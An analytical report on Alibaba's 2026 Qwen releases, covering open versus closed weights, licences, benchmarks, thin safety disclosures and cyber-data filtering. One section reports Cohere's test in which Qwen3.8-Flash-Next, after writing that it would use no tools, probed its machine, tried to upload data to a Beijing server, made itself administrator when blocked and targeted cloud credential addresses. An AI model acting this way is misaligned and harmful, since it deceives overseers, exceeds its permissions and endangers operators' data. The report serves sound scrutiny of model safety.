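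The model has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them for each token. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, points out that the 125 billion figure excludes a table of 51 billion more. The table stores information about short sequences of tokens. The model looks up entries in it instead of computing with all of it, so the table adds a lot to the memory the model needs but little to the computation.

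Flash-Next has a stricter licence than Max. Any company that sells access to models or an AI work assistant must get a separate licence before it uses Flash-Next commercially, whatever its revenue. Users on the model's Hugging Face page asked why it wasn't under Apache 2.0. Small hosts can freely sell access to Qwen3.8-Max, which is much larger. The difference makes commercial sense, because few companies can afford to host a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, while many could undercut Alibaba on a cheap one. It is hard to see a safety reason for it, since the Flash-Next licence restricts harmful use only by requiring users to comply with the law.

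Alibaba also updated its paid Max service after the August release. *Qwen3.8-Max*, an entry in an online model directory, lists a version dated 2 September, three weeks after the weights came out. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* classifies that version as proprietary, with no weights available. The update may be modest, but people who had downloaded the August weights no longer had the same model as Alibaba's paying customers, and the newest Max was closed again well before Qwen4.

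### What Alibaba published about safety

Alibaba published the Qwen3.8-Max weights without a technical report. There is a model card on Hugging Face, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says there was none. The card describes the architecture, lists about 30 benchmark results and explains how to run the model. It has no safety section, no refusal rates and no results from tests of whether the model would help someone make a weapon, break into a network or escape its operators' control. It also doesn't explain why Alibaba considered the weights safe to publish. The card for Qwen3.8-27B has the same gaps.

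The closest either card comes is a note on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests whether models can write whole code projects. The team blocked commands that would have let models cheat by downloading the finished project. As with the work on reward hacking in May, the team wanted a valid score.

The Qwen team did publish a technical report on 31 August, but it covers the architecture of Flash-Next. According to IntuitionLabs, the team reported that the design matches or nearly matches the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with far less computation.

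Alibaba may have tested Qwen3.8-Max for dangerous capabilities and kept the results private. Publishing reassuring results would have had little downside. By early August, independent testers had measured Kimi K3's hacking ability and, according to The Decoder, found it well short of the best Western models. A similar result for Qwen3.8-Max would have been the most direct evidence that it was safe to release, but Alibaba cited no such result.

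## Qwen4-Max closed again, November and December 2026

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, 96 days after publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but kept the new model's weights private. Customers can use it through Alibaba's cloud service or apps such as QwenStudio and QwenWork. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, the company said smaller versions with public weights would follow soon. Alibaba published the first on 4 December.

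### What changed in the model

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, like its predecessor, but uses only 71 billion of them for each token, down from 95 billion. The total excludes another 328 billion parameters in a lookup table like the one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Deutscher, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*).

The model keeps Gated DeltaNet, the running summary that Qwen3.8-Max used for long texts, and adds QSA, a method that skips parts of the text not needed for the answer. Alibaba also changed the shortcuts that carry corrections back through the layers during training, giving Qwen4-Max four channels where most models have one. Gates adjust the flow through these channels, which Deutscher says reduces training errors and cost.

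Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, a quarter less than for the September version of Qwen3.8-Max. The price of cached input, text the model has already processed at an earlier step, fell much further, from about $0.24 per million tokens to $0.075. The older figure is calculated from the discount that Artificial Analysis lists. Cached input matters a great deal on long tasks because an agent rereads its own history at every step. Running the Intelligence Index on the older model took 14.6 billion input tokens and 151 million output tokens.

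### Alibaba's scores and the independent ones

| Measure | Source of the figure | Qwen4-Max | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding agents) | Alibaba | 75.7 | Claude Opus 5.5: 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | Alibaba | 48.5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 59.6; Kimi K3.1: 67.2 |
| Cost per task on Work360 (professional tasks) | Alibaba | $1.67 | Qwen3.8-Max: $4.43 |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Artificial Analysis | 43 | Qwen3.8-Max, September version: 34 |
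| Cost per task on the index | Artificial Analysis | $3.27 | Qwen3.8-Max, September version: $10.02 |

Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. Stan relays a less flattering reading of Alibaba's own charts, in which Qwen4-Max was just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test and far behind both rivals on another.

Independent results support Alibaba's claims about cost better than its claims about rank. Artificial Analysis found that a task on its index cost 67 percent less with Qwen4-Max than with Qwen3.8-Max, close to the roughly 60 percent saving Alibaba reported on Work360, its in-house test covering 721 specialised fields. On Arena.ai, a site that ranks models, Qwen4-Max provisionally placed first among Chinese models and fifth overall, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

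Qwen4-Max's nine-point lead on the index is over the September version of Qwen3.8-Max, a closed, hosted update to the model Alibaba published in August. The August weights are unlikely to score much higher than the update, so Qwen4-Max is probably at least as far ahead of the best Qwen model anyone can download. A release threshold between the two would fit these scores, as one would have fit Qwen3.7-Max's scores in May.

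### The safety claims

Alibaba made claims for Qwen4-Max unlike any that came with earlier Max launches. The most specific was that it had sorted the cybersecurity material in its training data by intent, keeping what helps defenders verify, find and fix vulnerabilities and removing what would make the model better at attacking.

Alibaba also changed how the model learns to program. This kind of training usually uses automatic tests to check whether the model's code works. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that Alibaba added checks for security flaws such as code injection, where an attacker slips commands into a program's input, and broken access controls, which let users reach data that isn't theirs. Alibaba reported a gain over the previous model on a test of writing secure code. The new training should make the software that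 customers build with Qwen4-Max safer, but it does little to stop someone from using the model to attack other people's software.

Alibaba added dedicated safety datasets and further training after the main run to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The accounts of the launch don't mention removing CBRN material from the training data. If Alibaba relied on later training alone, the model may still contain that knowledge and have been trained only to withhold it.

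Alibaba's internal experts reviewed the result and concluded that the model had become substantially better at cyber defence and significantly safer against offensive use. Singh, citing Reuters, adds that internal tests found no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, a Vietnamese news report, gives a narrower version, in which the tests found no evidence that the model could greatly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks.

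A model can be very capable in a dangerous field and still add little to what a user could do with other tools. The reports also leave out which tasks the testers set and whether the model's refusals were active. Testing with refusals on is reasonable for a hosted model, because customers can't remove them, but it would understate what someone could do with the weights. The Argentine news site La Opinión notes that nobody outside Alibaba had verified the safety results.

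More detail on chemistry would have been especially useful. Alibaba advertised an Alzheimer's experiment in which Qwen4-Max made 454 tool calls and 3,239 metric evaluations to design 24 candidate molecules. The skills needed to optimise a drug overlap with those needed to design a poison, and Alibaba didn't report how it had tested for that risk.

On its *Model Governance* page, Alibaba also forbids using Qwen products and services for fraud, surveillance without consent, or getting around security safeguards, among other things. It can enforce these bans only on models it hosts, such as Qwen4-Max, and the Apache 2.0 license doesn't include them.

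### How filtering by intent works

Filtering by intent sorts training material by its purpose. Removing every text about hacking would be the simplest way to keep a model from learning to hack, but it would also remove most of what a defender needs to know. The filter keeps an exercise in repairing a flaw in a web server and removes one in breaking in through the same flaw. With millions of documents or exercises, a developer would normally have another model do the sorting.

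Alibaba hasn't explained how it drew the line, how much it removed, or whether it filtered the pretraining text, the exercises for later training, or both. These choices matter because defensive and offensive knowledge overlap so much. Fixing a vulnerability and exploiting it both start with finding it. Defenders often prove that a flaw is real by writing a small program that triggers it, which is already a basic attack. Attackers can also compare the code before and after a repair to find the flaw, then look for computers that haven't been updated.

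The filter can therefore remove practice in the later stages of an attack, such as turning a flaw into a reliable exploit, moving through a network and avoiding detection. It can't remove the ability to find flaws without making the model worse at defence, and Alibaba says the model's defensive ability improved. Measuring the filter's effect would require a comparison on realistic attacks, ideally against a copy trained on unfiltered data. Alibaba published no such comparison.

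Research on filtering training data gives some reason for optimism, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data with potentially misusable biology texts removed. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, including up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner.

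The same study found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Qwen4-Max accepts a million tokens at once and is built to use tools, so a user could give it a manual on attack techniques. It is also hundreds of times larger than the models in the study and very good at programming, so it may be able to work out much of what the filter removed. Cyber skills are probably harder to filter out than biological knowledge, because much of hacking is ordinary programming.

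Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*) that stripping out offensive material is a good way to make open-weight models harder to misuse. He said it balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method can remove the risk completely.

Li's point about open-weight models makes Alibaba's choice look odd. Alibaba announced the filter for the model it kept on its own servers, and accounts of the small model it published in December don't mention filtering. Filtering is most valuable when outsiders have the weights, because they can train away a model's refusals but can't easily restore knowledge it never had. A company that runs a model on its own servers has other defences.

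### Whether Alibaba closed the model for safety

Alibaba announced the safeguards and the closed weights together. None of the reports on the launch quotes the company saying that one explains the other, or giving any other reason for keeping the weights private.

Some of the coverage makes it easy to infer that Alibaba withheld the weights for security reasons. Bloomberg's launch story, which The Straits Times carried, presents the security measures as a response to incidents that had raised concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models. Ding and Anderson, also writing for Bloomberg, mention the missing weights right after the reduced offensive abilities, then explain why hackers like models they can run themselves. This context is useful, but it comes from the journalists, who don't attribute the reasoning to Alibaba.

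Safety would be a strange reason for Alibaba to withhold the weights, because it reported finding no significant danger. It could still have been cautious because it didn't fully trust its tests, or because it knew that safeguards are weaker once weights are public. But it had published Qwen3.8-Max in August without releasing any safety results, so it would have to have become much more cautious in three months.

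Stan links the new safeguards to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including an October report by the AI company Cohere on how the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next behaved in a test. The Chinese government had also begun to treat hacking ability as an export problem.

### Tencent, Moonshot and the draft export ban

In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the deployment abroad of large language models that count as "world-leading".

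Alibaba's competitors took similar steps around the same time. Moonshot said in October that it had deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, said in November that it had limited the cybersecurity training of its Hy4 model to defence. At an event in Hong Kong that month, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm.

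By contrast, Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. A developer worried about hacking could therefore give defenders time to prepare and still release its model openly.

The draft ban gives Chinese companies a reason to remove offensive skills whether their models are open or closed. It may also make public weights less attractive, since anyone abroad can download them, while a company can block foreign customers from a hosted service. But Alibaba was selling Qwen4-Max abroad in dollars, so keeping the weights private wouldn't by itself have satisfied a rule against deploying a model overseas. Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, headlined its October briefing on the controls "not the end of open weight".

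### The SemiAnalysis count

Alibaba's disclosures were unusual in China, though they look thin beside the safety reports of the leading American companies. In October SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the review found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Nine models, or 1.1 percent, had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably had statements too general to count as results.

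The researchers looked through model cards, launch notes and technical reports for 741 product models and 116 research models. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that they required a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, on topics such as harmful output, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A developer's claim to have trained or tested a model for safety wasn't enough.

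SemiAnalysis also didn't extend a result for one model to its other sizes. This lowers the percentage for a company like Alibaba, which often releases many sizes at once. If Alibaba had published test results for only the largest Qwen3 model, the other seven would still have counted as releases without results. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and count versions differently. It also stressed that companies may have run tests they didn't publish, and it gave no comparable figures for American developers.

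It also found that, however sizes are counted, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Chinese law didn't require them to publish such tests. China's new AI Safety Governance Framework, dated 14 September, warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their capabilities or acquire permissions without authorisation, but SemiAnalysis notes that it imposes no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do.

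Qwen4-Max came out after the review's cut-off date. Alibaba's statement that its tests found no significant high-risk capabilities might have counted as a substantive finding, since the review's definition doesn't require a number. Qwen4-Max would then be among the few Chinese models with a safety result at launch, even though outsiders could neither check the result nor repeat the test.

### Qwen4-35B-A3B

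Alibaba released its first open Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December under the Apache 2.0 license. It has 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion per token, plus a lookup table with another 20 billion. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model accepts images and video, and that users can choose among four levels of reasoning or turn reasoning off. Unlike the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max, it can handle a million tokens of context without an extension.

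It also runs on ordinary computers. According to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a version compressed to 3 bits per weight needs 18 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk space, so it can run on a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory. One developer got a 4-bit version to generate 123 tokens a second on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card from 2020.

The table compares the new model with other recent Qwen models. The two coding columns are Alibaba's own results, and the settings may differ between releases.

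| Model | Weights | DeepSWE 1.1 | NL2Repo-Bench | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | open, August | 42.2 | 42.3 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | open, August | 56.6 | 55.9 | 34 (hosted September version) |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | open, December | 61.8 | 51.7 | 25 |
| Qwen4-Max | closed, November | 75.7 | – | 43 |

On DeepSWE, a model that fits on a gaming card beat the 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba had published less than four months earlier. The advance looks much smaller on the independent index, where the new model is 5 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, 9 behind the September version of Qwen3.8-Max and 18 behind Qwen4-Max. Compared with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it scored three points higher on DeepSWE but 11 points lower on FrontierCode-AA, another software engineering test, and it also scored lower on graduate-level science. Its strength is cost, which Artificial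 Analysis put at $0.55 per task, about a sixth of the figure for Qwen3.8-27B.

The current version of the index also separates small and large models more than the summer version did. In August, Qwen3.8-27B was six points behind Qwen3.8-Max, 52 to 58. On version 5, it is 14 points behind the September update. The update may account for some of the wider gap, but the new index also has harder tests, and the easier ones probably partly explain why the small models seemed so close to the flagship in August.

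Competition probably influenced the timing. On 21 November Thinking Machines Lab, the American company co-founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini, a rival of similar size. Alibaba's model came out 13 days later and scored five points higher on the index. Some developers had hoped for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen4, but Alibaba hadn't published one by 4 December.

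Neither TechNode's summary of the model card nor the longer article on 凤凰网 mentions a safety test, a refusal rate or filtering of the training data. If Alibaba trained the small model on the same filtered data as Qwen4-Max, it would have had good reason to say so, because the filter would protect a model that anyone can alter. On the same day, TechNode reported that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models. The accounts of Alibaba's release mention no such conditions for either the small model or Qwen4-Max.

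## Outside tests of the published models, and what can be corrected after release

Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, and other people can repeat the test on the same files. This is especially useful for Qwen, because Alibaba has published few safety results. But outsiders can't see the data and exercises Alibaba trained its models on.

The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by the Stanford research centre CRFM, grades the company on what it discloses. It gave Alibaba 0 on the first question, about how the company acquired its training data. The most relevant document the graders found was the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which gives the number of tokens and languages and lists broad kinds of text, such as code and books. A low grade for disclosure is not evidence that Qwen3 is dangerous. But the missing information mattered in October 2026,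 when a competitor found a Qwen model doing something nobody could fully explain.

OpenAI included Qwen3 only as a comparison in a risk study in August 2025. Before publishing the weights of its own gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that someone else could do with it, and compared it with other open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models, and OpenAI counted this in favour of release. Alibaba has published nothing like this test of marginal risk for any Qwen model.

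### What Cohere found

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, published a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 26 October 2026, using a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened when the model had to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads.

Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the files in a temporary folder and checked which file-transfer programs the machine had. It read the machine's settings for looking up internet addresses. Then it tried to upload a short test string to a storage space on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

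The upload failed because Cohere ran the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Cohere wrote that on a developer's laptop, the request would have reached the server "before anyone noticed". When Cohere reran the same prompt from a clean start, the model wrote a correct rule.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. It estimated that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could see up to 100 such attempts. This assumes customers' tasks resemble Cohere's tests, which are about security and may be unusually likely to lead a model towards network commands. Because the behaviour is so rare, the estimate also probably rests on very few events. If Cohere saw only one, the true rate could be several times higher or far lower.

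In a separate test, also offline, the model tried to set up a disk in the machine's memory, which requires administrator rights. When the system blocked this, the model used a Linux trick to make itself an administrator inside the container.

### Completing the model's own command

Cohere also looked for the trigger by giving the model the beginning of the command from the failed upload and sampling hundreds of possible endings. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the command targeted 169.254.169.254, the address where servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, although its sandbox had no real keys to return.

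Next, Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of endings with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. The most common watchlist address was an Alibaba file proxy.

These percentages are much higher than one in 100,000 because they measure how the model finishes a suspicious command that somebody else has started, not how often it starts one. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that critics objected to the method for this reason, saying Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour.

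Some of the increase is also unsurprising, because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from. If both watchlist figures are shares of all endings, the proportion of addresses on the watchlist doubled, from about one in eight before the change to one in four after it, a much smaller increase than the rise from 0.5 to 23 percent. The experiment still shows that the model had learned particular Alibaba addresses and could produce them without being given one.

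### A training leftover or a back door

Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, which carries a Reuters report, the innocent explanation Cohere allowed for was that Alibaba hadn't cleaned out data from the environments where it trained the model.

Outside researchers found that explanation more likely. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of simulated workplaces, and it runs its own cloud. If many of the exercises saved their results to storage in Beijing, the model would have developed a habit of saving files there, and could do so even when it shouldn't. The test string fits this explanation because programs often send one to check that storage works, but someone looking for a way to smuggle out data might start with one too.

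After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere uploaded the raw records to Hugging Face, along with a script to reproduce the test. One researcher who analysed the records concluded that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a back door for user data. A back door that opens once in 100,000 steps and sends placeholder text would also be a strange design, though that doesn't rule one out.

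Better access to the training environments could settle the question, but only Alibaba has them. Willison (2025), in *6th May 2025*, had already relayed this concern about Qwen3 from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models. Lambert wrote that many companies couldn't use Chinese models even on their own machines, because the training data is closed, so nobody can rule out, for example, that a model adds back doors to the code it writes. He also noted that weights alone can't send information to their creators, but an agent that uses those weights and can run commands on a connected machine can send data out.

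Cohere has a commercial interest in the answer. CNA notes that Cohere competes with open-weight models and sells to governments and businesses as a "sovereign AI" provider, meaning that customers keep control of their systems. Nichols (2026), in *Concerning behaviour*, reports that Cohere had set up a cyber division earlier the same month and that this was the division's first finding. The page description for Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* advertises advice on protecting an enterprise, which Cohere also sells. This interest is a reason to read Cohere's interpretation with care, but it matters less for the raw records, which anyone can check.

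CNA reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, and the later article in The Indian Express includes the critics' case but no reply from the company.

### Who can fix it

Cohere's test also shows how to contain this fault. A company can cut the agent's machine off from the internet or allow connections only to addresses it has approved, and it can block the address that hands out access keys. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said companies should treat open models like any program they download from the internet, but that he wasn't asking for full regulation.

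These measures require no changes to the published weights and no help from Alibaba, but they depend on the company running the model wanting to keep its data from being sent to Beijing. Someone who uses a model to attack others wants it to do harm, and also controls the network settings. Operators of a published model can therefore do a lot about accidents but very little about misuse.

Alibaba's lack of monitoring makes even accidental problems harder to find. Suppose a thousand companies each run the model for 10,000 steps a week. At Cohere's upper estimate, a company that was looking would see an attempt about once every ten weeks and might dismiss it as a glitch. The operator of a single service running all 10 million steps would see 100 attempts a week and could recognise the pattern. Alibaba is in that position with its hosted models but not with the copies other people run.

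### Downloads and derivatives

How many copies would need correcting is hard to say, because the available figures count different things.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | over 1 billion downloads, 113,000 variations | Qwen on Hugging Face |
| spring 2026 | 41 percent of a year's downloads | all Chinese models on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | over 3 billion downloads, over 300,000 derivatives | more than 460 Qwen models on Hugging Face and ModelScope |

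The January figures come from Jordamøn's newsletter, the spring figure from a Hugging Face report that CNA cites, and the August figures from Alibaba by way of eWeek. The August total includes a second site, so the apparent tripling of downloads in seven months between the first and last rows is not a like-for-like comparison. Alibaba didn't say how it counted, or how many of the 460 models are compressed copies or variants of the same release.

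Download counts also don't show how many users a model has. One company can download the same model hundreds of times as it starts new servers, while another downloads it once and copies it to all its machines. A cumulative total never falls, so it can't show how many people still run Qwen2.5 or how many have moved to Qwen3.8.

Counts of derivatives have the opposite problem, because they include only published models. They leave out a company that trains Qwen on its own documents and keeps the result private. They also include many compressed copies and experiments that hardly anyone uses.

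If Alibaba publishes a repaired Qwen model, derivatives of the old one stay unrepaired because each is a separate set of files. To get the repair, their developers have to repeat their own training on the new version. Some will do so for better performance, but others already have a working product and no reason to change it.

### Rapid release as iterative deployment

A defender of Alibaba's approach could call it iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI in small steps and learning from how people use it. The argument for it is that laboratory tests miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 calls, a developer that makes 10,000 test calls has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance. A developer that releases modest improvements often should therefore discover problems while they are still small.

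Qwen's open releases often improve in small steps. Alibaba's best open score on SWE-bench Pro rose by less than three points between February and April 2026, but the Max weights published in August scored another 14 points higher.

The time between releases matters as much as the size of the step, because someone has to find a model's problems before the next one comes out. Cohere published its findings 61 days after Alibaba released Flash-Next. In August 2026 Alibaba published the Max weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Flash-Next within two weeks, so nobody could have learned much from one before the next arrived, and the three were in practice one large step. The first open Qwen4 model came 100 days after Flash-Next and 39 days after Cohere's report, which was long enough to learn from the earlier release.

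Flash-Next is the release that Alibaba came closest to presenting as an invitation to outside testing. OODA Loop reports that Alibaba published the weights so developers could evaluate the prototype of the Qwen4 architecture, and SemiAnalysis adds that the early release was meant to give them time to prepare for the full family. A rival that chose to examine the model also made a security finding, which supports the argument for scrutiny. But no one is obliged to test an open model, and many of the 460 have probably had no such examination.

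The argument also depends on the developer acting on what outsiders find. Stan links Qwen4-Max's safeguards to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, but Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max only 16 days after Cohere's report. That is not enough time to filter the data for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and train the model, so Alibaba must have planned most of this work earlier. Other outside criticism could still have influenced it.

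Filtering out offensive cyber material also addresses a different problem, because Flash-Next seems to have learned its unwanted behaviour from ordinary computer-use exercises. The natural fix would be to remove real server addresses from the training environments and penalise the model for network access its task doesn't need. Alibaba may have done this for Qwen4, but the coverage of Qwen4-Max and of the small open Qwen4 model doesn't mention it. Anyone can easily check the new open model by running a test similar to Cohere's script.

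A published Qwen model remains available whatever Alibaba changes in the next one. Most users who want a better assistant will upgrade, so iterative deployment can work reasonably well for them, but people who want a model for harm can keep whichever version suits them, including one with its safeguards already removed. Old models also stay useful for a long time. Alibaba's researchers were still using a 2024 base model when they built Qwen3Guard in 2025.

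Closed models fit iterative deployment better because the developer can watch, correct and withdraw them. A developer could combine closed and open release by offering a model as a service and studying how customers use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Alibaba followed this order with Qwen3.8-Max, but it promised on the first day of the preview to publish the weights and named no finding that would have led it to withhold them.

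## Does the split show what Alibaba considers safe to publish?

Alibaba has said it publishes small Qwen models because developers want sizes they can run. It doesn't appear to have said why it keeps the strongest ones closed. Commentators have suggested revenue and competition as reasons, and some coverage of Qwen4-Max includes hints that safety is another.

Thorbecke argues that Alibaba sells its best models because free ones can't cover their training costs. If she is right, we would expect Alibaba to keep closed whichever models customers will pay for, whether or not they are dangerous. When it does publish a strong model, we would expect the licence to stop other companies from reselling it.

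Lv attributes the August release to competition. DeepSeek and others had won customers with cheap open models, so Alibaba gave up some API income to gain influence over the software agents people will build next. If Lv is right, Alibaba has reason to open its models when a rival's open model is ahead, and less reason when its own model leads.

Nobody at Alibaba has publicly given safety as the reason for keeping the Max models closed. The idea comes from coverage of Qwen4-Max, such as the report in The Straits Times. If Alibaba did withhold weights for safety, it would presumably have a criterion for doing so, test models against it before publishing, and keep the more dangerous models closed.

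Most of Alibaba's decisions to keep a model closed fit all three motives. The cases that help tell the motives apart are a strong model that it published, a weak one that it kept closed, and any decision it made while a rival's open model was ahead.

### Alibaba's safety commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, it gave Alibaba Cloud a D-minus, the lowest grade among the Chinese companies, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. No company scored above a C. Alibaba Cloud failed the category for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain which dangers they look for and how they respond. It had no public framework.

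The institute's reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, but those rules apply to models already in use and don't help a company decide whether to publish weights.

In December 2024 Alibaba joined other Chinese companies in signing general safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. These included red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find serious threats. Alibaba didn't sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, although its Chinese rival Zhipu, now Z.ai, did. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable.

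OpenAI tied its release of the gpt-oss weights in August 2025 to a threshold of this kind. Its safety framework has a "High" level for biological and chemical risk, which a model reaches if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI published gpt-oss after a version it had trained for worst-case misuse stayed below High. Critics can argue that the level is too lenient or the tests too easy, but they know what result should have stopped the release, whereas nobody outside Alibaba knows this about Qwen3.8-Max.

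Alibaba may have an internal rule that it doesn't disclose. In that case, the only evidence of the rule is the pattern of releases.

### Five decisions

| Decision | Safety threshold | Revenue | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max closed, January 2025 | weak: Alibaba promised the weights a month later | fits | doesn't fit: DeepSeek-R1 was open and ahead on some tests |
| Qwen3-Max closed, September 2025 | weak: an open Qwen model was about as strong | fits | doesn't clearly fit: strong open rivals existed |
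| Plus, Omni and Max closed, spring 2026 | possible for Omni and Qwen3.7-Max | fits | fits for Qwen3.7-Max, then the top Chinese model |
| Qwen3.8-Max opened, August 2026 | possible only if the threshold had risen | partly fits: the licence restrains resellers | fits: Kimi K3 was ahead |
| Qwen4-Max closed, November 2026 | possible | fits | fits if Alibaba was ahead again |

In February and again in August 2026, Alibaba released open models that scored higher on the Intelligence Index than its closed flagship, so it cannot be using a fixed threshold of general capability to decide which models to keep closed. If it has a threshold, that threshold must have risen both times, and Alibaba announced neither change.

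Alibaba may have kept the same threshold throughout for a narrower ability, such as breaking into real networks, but it hasn't published the scores needed to check. On the coding-agent test DeepSWE, which is at least related, the closed Qwen3.7-Max scored about half as high as the open Qwen3.8-27B.

In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 put pressure on Alibaba to publish a strong reasoning model. That competition probably explains why Alibaba released the small QwQ-32B in March, but it didn't lead the company to release the weights of Max, the flagship it was selling.

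Keeping Qwen3-Max's weights private stopped other companies from selling the model but did little to protect its design. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reports that it used the same architecture as the Qwen3 models Alibaba had published in April. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3-Max was about level with Alibaba's best open model. The Decoder also reports that a preview ranked third on Text Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A high ranking there helps to sell a model but is little evidence of whether it is dangerous.

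Any of the motives, including safety and profit, could explain most of the closures of spring 2026. For example, Alibaba published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and three days later launched the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, claiming the best scores on six major programming benchmarks, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026).

Qwen3.6-Plus is more informative because its predecessor had an open counterpart. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba planned to distribute the model through Wukong, its agent platform for businesses, which connects to the 20 million users of its workplace app DingTalk. Alibaba stopped publishing the Plus weights just as the model became part of a product it was selling to companies.

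#### Publishing when behind

The last three Max launches fit a pattern in which Alibaba publishes its flagship when a Chinese rival is ahead and sells access to it when Alibaba leads. Qwen3.7-Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Intelligence Index in May, and Alibaba kept it closed. In August, Qwen3.8-Max was behind Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Alibaba published it. Qwen4-Max provisionally ranked first among Chinese models on Arena.ai in November, and Alibaba kept it closed.

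Three launches are a small sample, and Alibaba's lead in November was doubtful. Clubic's *Qwen4-Max* reports that the model came first in only 4 of the 16 tests Alibaba published at launch. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) lists DeepSWE scores of 75.7 for Qwen4-Max and 75.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, practically a tie. The rule also fails for Qwen2.5-Max. But it explains why Alibaba opened one Max model between two closed ones, which is hard to explain by revenue.

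#### What Alibaba kept to sell

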